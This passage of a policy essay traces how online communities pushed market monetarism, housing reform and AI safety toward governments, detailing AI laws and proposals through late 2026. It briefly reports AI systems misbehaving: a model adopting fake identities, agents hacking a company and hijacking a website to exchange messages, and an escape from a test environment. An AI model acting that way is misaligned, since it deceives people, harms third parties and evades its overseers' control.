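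Another large donor to effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Grantees lost money they had expected, and the scandal tainted people who had never dealt with him. A year later, Byline Times was still citing FTX in its criticism of the British taskforce. Horizon has tried to reduce this kind of risk by raising money from other foundations, including the investor Joe Lonsdale's.

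White House appointments end when the president leaves. Donald Trump's administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports in 2025, and David Sacks, then its AI adviser, treated the safety movement as an opponent. He later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, so officials either embrace AI safety or push back against it. She said AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

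Congressional fellows were better protected from a change of president, since Senators Rounds and Young are Republicans and Heinrich and Blumenthal are Democrats. Think tanks also keep operating under new administrations. RAND received another $2.5 million in May 2025, four months after Trump returned to office, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

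After Sunak lost the July 2024 election, the new Labour government asked Clifford, who had advised Sunak, to write its plan for AI. The plan he delivered in January 2025 was mostly about economic growth.

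## What governments have adopted on AI risk

By December 2026, California and the European Union required the largest AI developers to publish or file safety plans and to report serious incidents, and could fine those that did not comply. No government had ordered a pause in AI development or limited how capable an AI system may be.

Besides a six-month pause, the March 2023 letter called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of the largest systems and computing clusters, audits, and liability for harm. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most capable models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

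| Demand | Closest measure by December 2026 | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| A pause, or a limit on capability | A draft bill in the US House, a California report, an offer from OpenAI's leaders | Discussed by officials |
| A licence before release | A US government review of new models, under unpublished rules | Partly adopted |
| Outside audits | A promise by six companies to hire auditors | Partly adopted |
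| Liability for harm | A vetoed California bill, a draft bill in the US House | Discussed by officials |
| Safety plans and incident reports | Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU | Made binding, and in California and the EU carried out |

China requires companies to pass a security assessment, something like a licence, before they offer a chatbot to the public. Its rules serve mainly to control political content.

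### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release, but they faced no penalty for breaking the promise. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first American legal duty for developers of the largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the finished model, and the results of its safety tests.

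Biden's order counted a model as dangerous if it could escape "human control or oversight" through deception, which had been the forums' main worry for two decades. But it only required companies to report to the government, so a company whose tests went badly could disclose the results and release the model anyway. Probably no model had crossed the reporting threshold when he signed it.

Two days later Rishi Sunak opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listing problems of control among the reasons. The declaration imposed no obligations, so it belongs on the lowest step, though so many governments rarely discuss an idea from internet forums.

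At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this conditional promise is the closest companies have come to the pause that the 2023 letter called for. However, each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

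### The safety institutes and the reversal of 2025

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own institute. Neither could demand access to a model or block a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before public release, and late that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company. The institutes therefore reached the fourth step (carried out) without passing through the third.

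Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule making the reports quarterly but had not finished it. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Like the Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy, it was as easy to undo as to adopt because no legislature had voted for it.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation presented what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI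 Impact Summit* (2026) calls the "rejection of global governance".

Both institutes kept working under their new names. In 2026 the British institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Ministers who were not interested in extinction risk still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, and the same staff could find out. Members of Congress have since proposed writing CAISI into law.

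### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 827 and SB 79 to allow taller buildings near transit, introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction. The legislature passed the bill by large margins that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53.

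| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before training | Protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down fully, write a safety plan | Nothing |
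| Safety plan | Follow it and publish it with sensitive parts removed | The same, for large developers only |
| Release | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
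| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, with lawsuits by the state | No new liability |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Employees | Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for whistleblowers |

If a company spent $500 million on the computing for a model and its violation of the law led to someone's death, the state could have sought up to $50 million under SB 1047, or $150 million for a second violation. Under SB 53 it can seek up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely counts as large.

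The rule on release matters more than the fines. SB 1047 would have let the state ask a court to stop a company from releasing a model that the state thought unreasonably dangerous. SB 53 instead requires the company to describe the danger and follow its own plan, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The law does make it an offence to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It also requires plans to cover the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, and protects employees who report a company for ignoring its plan.

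### Who opposed SB 1047

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Some of the opponents had an obvious commercial interest, but people without one also found their arguments persuasive.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. He compared AI developers to a maker of electric motors, who cannot know whether a customer will put one in a blender or a bomb. Supporters replied that the bill covered only the few companies able to spend $100 million on training, and only if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent disasters.

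Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was concerned about the bill's effect on models that anyone can download. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines, and it might stop sharing its models if it were responsible for what others did with them. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the result. Li still opposed the bill.

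OpenAI said the federal government should handle such risks. That was a reasonable division of responsibility, but Congress had passed nothing, so in practice there would be no law unless a state passed one.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. Anthropic asked for changes. In August, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models (the most capable ones) and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

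Newsom's reason for the veto sounded like a call for a broader law. He objected that the bill judged models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, so it could give the public false confidence while a smaller model caused harm. He then asked Li and two colleagues to lead a working group. Its report recommended transparency, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that recommendation, as his office explains in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Li, one of the best-known critics of the vetoed bill, thus helped design SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

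Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another leader of that group, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law's first year. It argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### One senator, two causes

Wiener took two years to pass his AI law and more than seven to pass his transit housing law. He kept the building heights in the housing law but limited where it applied, so it is strong in the places it covers. In the AI law, he kept the computing threshold but dropped most of the duties, so it covers every leading American developer but requires fairly little of each.

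Wiener's work on both housing and AI bills suggests that a state legislator willing to carry an unpopular bill more than once is useful to any movement that lacks allies in Washington. It is weaker evidence of a close link between the two movements. Open Philanthropy funded groups in both, but their members differed a good deal. Wiener also represents San Francisco, which has one of the country's worst housing shortages and many of its AI companies, so a senator from there would hear about both issues. Pelosi, whose seat in Congress Wiener later sought, opposed his AI bill in 2024.

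A clause in SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, much as state housing laws backed by YIMBY campaigners limit local control over zoning.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course in a single year. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after the sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, accepted a version close to California's, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois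 has since passed a third law of this kind, based on safety plans, disclosure and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, carries "systemic risk". Since August 2025 the developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and not proceed with a model that exceeds it.

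Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. The promises that companies made at Seoul thus became something close to law in Europe. However, most of the AI Act deals with ordinary harms such as biased hiring software, and the Commission proposed it in 2021, before policymakers paid the movement much attention.

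### Preemption against the movement

State preemption of city housing rules helps YIMBYs because states are more willing than cities to allow new homes. AI safety advocates have had their successes in the states, so federal preemption would erase them. California's housing laws let cities allow more homes than the state requires, whereas most AI companies that favour preemption want a single national rule that no state may exceed.

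In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had state attorneys general, Republican governors, musicians and campaigners for children's safety online, and these other opponents had far more influence with Republican senators.

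That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some of the states' broadband money. A national framework proposed in 2026 would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Companies have strong reasons to want one rule, since complying with fifty different laws would be expensive. Some have spent heavily to get it. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules.

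The preemption clause went through three versions in 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the bill would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the bill could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while industry groups disliked its audits.

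In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. It would override state rules only on catastrophic risk and leave states their powers over privacy, consumer protection and children's safety. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reported that this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. The change did less for the safety movement, because the state laws it had won deal with catastrophic risk. In November Trahan published a version that lets states go further than the federal rules, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

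### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Vance praised the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

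The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is now to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord remains voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could comply fully for months before anyone outside it had checked a model.

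It still goes further than the 2023 promises to Biden, which included no auditor or deadline, and it came from an administration that had mocked the movement a year earlier. Events probably caused more of the alarm in 2026 than essays did. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September Reuters reported that others had taken over a German website in May and used it to exchange messages. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment when she introduced the bill.

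The administration also reviews frontier models, under a framework it has not published. In September a coalition of groups asked it to publish the framework, arguing that Congress could not sensibly write such a review into law without seeing it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The review is a partial, informal version of licensing, which had seemed one of the movement's more ambitious demands in 2023.

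### Three proposals in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed an emergency off switch, and Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, the closest any legislator has come to the movement's most radical demand. Neither proposal had a vote scheduled.

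Anthropic meanwhile circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Other safety advocates were equally angry, and within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

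By early December there were three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the last of these a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
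|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |

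The July FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, went well beyond SB 53. It set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million instead of $1 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Companies would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a clause-by-clause reading posted on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's readers once argued about hypothetical machines, notes that the bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. It adds that three of the four kinds of incident on the bill's list need not involve any harm.

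The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, reviving the part of SB 1047 that companies fought hardest. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability, and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors. I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and no earlier American bill had tried to regulate its speed.

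The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as a floor that states may build on. It has one Republican supporter and will have to start again if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

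In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) explained his interest in AI risk in a way that is unusual for a senator. He wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and doubted that all his colleagues had been listening. He also mentioned the many AI companies and workers in California, but credited no book or blog.

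### Proposals for agreed limits

Newsom's position has changed too. On 18 November 2026 he released a report he had commissioned. It recommends that California be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, which goes beyond the bill he vetoed in 2024. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). They think a state is more likely than Congress to act within months.

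Britain is again seeking an international agreement on AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Countries have not yet agreed to the compact, whereas 28 signed the Bletchley declaration. Britain held the first summit but still has no statute on frontier models, because Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

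On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Brockman is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, which has fought the state laws.

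Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. The limit would be a score that no company could go below without proving its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The computing thresholds in the laws of California and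 Europe have a similar flaw, because a developer can make a model more capable without adding to the operations they count. But those thresholds only decide which developers have extra duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents. A poor measure could do more harm under a binding limit, where it could let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one.

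## How much credit the blogs deserve

Senator Adam Schiff did not credit any book or blog when he explained his interest in AI risk, and nobody named a blogger when the Federal Reserve's policy committee debated nominal GDP targets in 2011. But admirers have given bloggers enormous credit for what officials did, while opponents have dismissed them as a fad. Scott Sumner has received the most extreme praise and the most extreme dismissal.

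### Two verdicts on one blogger

Jeremy Fox, an ecologist, used Sumner's example to encourage his colleagues to blog more. In *Can blogging change how ecologists share ideas?*, Fox (2012) wrote that "an obscure economics blogger may just have saved the entire US economy". By his account, Sumner's idea won over more widely read bloggers, then prominent academics, Paul Krugman, a senior Fed official and Michael Woodford. In September 2012 the Fed announced a policy that Fox considered fairly close to nominal GDP targeting.

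Fox had the order of events roughly right, but that doesn't show that one event caused the next. The Fed's staff had sent its memo on nominal GDP targets before Krugman, Romer or Goldman Sachs endorsed the idea, and the 2012 programme contained no promise to restore lost spending. Sumner reprinted the passage in the Money Illusion post *Other fields are taking notice* and replied that it greatly exaggerated his role. He thought it gave too little credit to the other market monetarists, especially Nick Rowe, who had advised Fox on the article but barely appears in it.

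Fox also made a milder claim that is easier to defend. He called Sumner an extreme case and thought the real difference between economics and ecology was that many senior economists blog or read blogs, so a newcomer with a good argument could reach them without publishing in a journal.

In early 2013 the Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics, dismissed market monetarism. Mises Wire's *The Rise and Fall of Market Monetarism* consigned it to "the dustbin of failed economic doctrines" and expected it to barely outlive its first Kindle book. The article noted that total spending had reached $15.8 trillion, almost 10% above its early 2008 peak, yet output had shrunk slightly in the last quarter of 2012 and unemployment was 7.9%. On this reading, the Fed had done what Sumner wanted and the policy had failed.

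But Sumner wanted spending to return to a rising path, which is much harder than regaining an old peak. Mises Wire puts his target at 3 to 5% growth a year. A path rising 4% a year from the 2008 peak would have reached about $17.4 trillion by the end of 2012, so spending was still about 9% short. Even at 3% a year, it was nearly 5% short. Fox and Mises Wire disagreed about whether the bloggers' policy was any good, but both wrongly assumed that the Fed had more or less adopted it. The prediction that the idea would soon die out was also wrong, since the Fed adopted a weaker version in 2020 and kept it until 2025.

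### The trouble with studying successes

Market monetarism, YIMBY reform and AI safety all reached officials, so comparing only these three can't show how much the blogs mattered. Suppose 1,000 policy ideas have a following on blogs and 1,000 do not, and ten from each group reach officials. In that case blogs make no difference, but a writer who looked only at the ten successful ideas with blogs would find a plausible chain from post to policy for each one. Estimating the blogs' effect also requires counting the 990 failures, and nobody keeps a list of blog campaigns that failed.

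Each idea also had backers who were independent of the blogs. *Why printing more money could have stopped the Great Recession* (Lee, 2014) notes that Milton Friedman argued in 2000 that the Bank of Japan should buy long-term government bonds until the economy grew. William Niskanen, a chairman of the Cato Institute, had favoured something close to a nominal GDP target. Housing reformers had Glaeser and Gyourko's research and, later, money from technology executives. Nick Bostrom argued from an Oxford institute that AI risk was serious, and two Turing Award winners took up the cause in 2023.

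### Looking for fingerprints

Evidence of a blog's influence can include official documents that cite it or repeat its wording, dated records showing that an official encountered an idea before changing their mind, and officials' own accounts of what persuaded them. Citations are the least reliable of these, because people prefer to cite respectable names, as Woodford did when he credited Romer with the target. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), the political scientist Peter Hall compared ideas to subatomic particles, which "do not leave much of a trail" when they shift. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that blogs didn't matter.

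For market monetarism, the evidence of the blogs' influence is clearest up to Romer and weak after her. Her class had read the bloggers before she endorsed a nominal GDP target, and Ben Bernanke discussed her column with the FOMC. The idea then spread to other politicians. In August 2013 a reader told Sumner about a bill by Kevin Brady, a Republican congressman, to create a commission on the Fed's future. Brady wanted the commission to consider nominal GDP targeting alongside an inflation target and a gold standard. Congress never passed the bill.

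Sumner has also claimed that the Fed drifted towards his views. Share prices and bond yields fell sharply in December 2018, and the Fed then dropped two interest rate rises it had been expected to make. In 2019 he wrote on Econlib that this was a sign the Fed was starting to follow market forecasts instead of its models. This is weak evidence of influence, because central bankers watched markets long before 2009. Blogs probably got the target onto the Fed's agenda with better-known backers than it would otherwise have had, but there is little sign that they changed any of its decisions.

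The best evidence of copied wording comes from housing, where a version of Brian Hanlon's redraft became a California statute. But Hanlon was lobbying at the time, and the blogs' part was to help find people to join such a campaign. It is hard to say how much that mattered. Critics of zoning achieved little in the 1970s and 1980s, but they had neither the internet nor an urban housing shortage to cite, so comparing them with today's campaigners can't separate the effect of blogs from the effect of high rents.

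People such as Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny took the movement's concerns about AI risk with them into government. The forums' old worry about deceptive models also appeared in President Biden's 2023 order. But when Lori Trahan and Erin Houchin explained their support for the FRONTIER Act in 2026, they pointed to what recent AI systems had done or could do.

Popular attention online seems to have mattered less than these insiders did. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a study by another Schiff, the researcher Daniel Schiff, of whether attention to AI on social media leads Congress to pay attention. Members followed the public's lead on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its ethics. Fear of extinction fits neither category neatly, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, AI safety probably owes more to its forums than the other two movements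 owe to their blogs, because the forums produced both the argument and many of the people who carried it into government.

### Windows and shocks

The usual theory of how ideas reach governments comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. He described three streams that mostly run independently: officials come to see some conditions as problems, experts develop solutions, and politics changes through elections and shifts in public mood. An idea gets onto the agenda when the three meet during a short "policy window". People he called policy entrepreneurs then push their favourite solution, often one they had prepared for a different problem.

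Kingdon compared the world of experts to a "primeval soup", an image that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces. Ideas float about, combine and mostly fade, while years of articles, speeches and failed bills "soften up" the people who will eventually decide. Blogs fit this part of the theory well. They can keep a solution in circulation and get readers used to it, but they can't open the policy window.

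The dates support this division of labour. The Fed's interest rate reached the lower bound in December 2008, and Sumner started his blog seven weeks later. Market monetarists made gains while the economy was weak or inflation was low, and those gains ended after the inflation of 2021 and 2022. AI risk took far longer to reach policy. Overcoming Bias launched in 2006, and governments did almost nothing about AI risk for the next sixteen years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Biden signed his order within eleven months, although the forums' arguments had not suddenly improved.

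Housing had no such moment. According to Commons Library's account of Kingdon's theory, a policy window closes when the crisis passes, people believe the problem is solved, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Rents rose for years in the cities where the movement began, which gave voters no reason to believe the problem was solved. The window never quite closed, so Scott Wiener could bring back a bill to allow apartments near transit seven years after the first one failed.

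A shock doesn't determine the solution, though. The Fed answered the slump with bond purchases and promises about interest rates. Governments could have treated ChatGPT as a jobs or copyright issue and ignored extinction risk. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not automatically create opportunities for policy change. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them. By 2022, people worried about AI had think tanks, fellowships and contacts among ministers' advisers, whereas in 2008 Sumner had a rejected book manuscript and hardly any allies.

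Later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, when a proposal gets considered, and a decision window, when it can be adopted. Adoption depends more on votes and vetoes. Nominal GDP targeting was considered and rejected on the same day in November 2011. Signé also describes "venue shopping", in which campaigners move an issue to a friendlier institution. Housing advocates did this by moving from city councils to state legislatures, and AI safety advocates did it when Congress would not act. Market monetarists could hardly do it, since only the Fed sets American monetary policy.

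The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that researchers can decide whether a window was open by looking at whether the proposal succeeded. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge complaints that researchers use Kingdon's terms without defining or measuring them consistently. Of 3,459 articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, they counted only 334 that applied it. The theory describes well why the forums had to wait, but it can't be used to estimate how long they would have waited, or to tell whether officials would have come up with similar rules by themselves.

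### How an earlier monetarism won

Commentators outside government helped to overturn British economic policy in the 1970s, long before blogs existed. Hall studied how monetarism, the doctrine that governments should control inflation through the quantity of money, replaced the Keynesian practice of managing demand with taxes and spending.

Hall distinguished three sizes of policy change, which he called first, second and third order. For example, a government that pays pensions to relieve poverty in old age can change the amount, replace pensions with another method, or change the aim. He found that British officials had made first and second order changes largely by themselves and had mostly ignored outsiders. Outsiders had more influence on the third order change, the move to monetarism.

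It began with events that Keynesian theory could not easily explain, above all inflation and unemployment rising together. The Treasury's forecasts went wrong, and its attempts to hold down wages by agreement with the unions wore out both sides. In 1976 members of parliament forced the government to release details of the Treasury's secret economic model. New research institutes used the model, and brokerage houses in the City of London expanded their economic research. Journalists such as Samuel Brittan and William Rees-Mogg took up monetarism, and in Hall's view the press made it look more prominent than it was among British economists. Most of them, including those in government, were about as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970.

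Margaret Thatcher then adopted the doctrine, partly because it gave Conservatives new reasons for smaller government and weaker unions. After winning the 1979 election, she filled the cabinet's economic committees with believers, appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoted sympathetic civil servants. Hall thinks the collapse of the previous government's wage policy won her more votes than monetarism did, and he doesn't treat the commentators as the cause of her victory.

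The City analysts and columnists of the 1970s did much the same job as the bloggers after 2009, but the bloggers lacked two advantages. The Treasury had lost its monopoly on economic advice, whereas the Fed kept control of both the decision and the information. In 2011 the staff estimates used to judge how far spending was below its path were confidential. The market monetarists also had no political backer like Thatcher. No presidential candidate campaigned on nominal GDP, and no party found it useful.

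Hall's categories give another reason to credit the bloggers less. The Fed's 2012 thresholds and its 2020 promise to target average inflation changed its methods but kept its goals, so they were second-order changes, the kind that Hall found officials making with little outside help. A target for total spending would have replaced one of the goals, and the Fed never adopted it.

Even Thatcher's monetarism did not last in its pure form. Clift (2019), in *The Hollowing out of Monetarism*, argues that Hall overstated the change. Britain gave up strict money supply targets within a few years. Central bankers in Britain and the United States kept trying to steady the economy and relying on their own judgement, and ended up with a mixture of monetarist and Keynesian ideas. Even an idea that a prime minister embraced was only partly adopted, so the Fed's dilution of market monetarism looks fairly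 ordinary. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, add that a doctrine can fail without another replacing it, and that arguments among officials can matter as much as elections.

### A blog-born idea that stalled

Modern Monetary Theory (MMT) adds the missing comparison with a movement that failed. Its followers hold that a government that issues its own currency can never run out of it, needs taxes mainly to control inflation, and should guarantee everyone a job. Suppose idle workers and factories could produce another $100 billion of goods, and Congress wants to spend $150 billion. On this theory, Congress can create the first $100 billion but must use taxes to hold back roughly $50 billion of private spending so that prices don't rise.

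Modern monetary theory developed online even more than market monetarism did. Helgadóttir and Grosen (2024), in *Indie Economics*, trace it to a 1990s mailing list and then to blogs, podcasts and Twitter, with few articles in leading journals. The hedge fund manager Warren Mosler supported it by paying for academic research at centres in Kansas City and New York State, according to HuffPost. Its best-known advocate, Stephanie Kelton, edited a blog while she was chief economist for the Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee, as The Nation's *The Rock-Star Appeal of Modern Monetary Theory* reports. She later advised Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the theory should be a larger part of the debate, and in 2020 Kelton's book *The Deficit Myth* became a bestseller.

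Sumner never had politicians like these on his side, but he did have economists. Krugman, Larry Summers and Kenneth Rogoff all attacked MMT, and Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, called it "just wrong". When the University of Chicago asked 42 leading economists about MMT's claims, 38 answered and none agreed. Helgadóttir and Grosen think that popular and professional standing can conflict. Kelton attracted followers by saying openly what sort of society she wanted, while economists earn their colleagues' respect by avoiding such statements. Of her 32 most popular tweets on MMT, 19 made a moral or political claim. The study's eight interviewees were all active supporters of MMT, so the study is better evidence of what attracted people to the theory than of how many people the theory persuaded.

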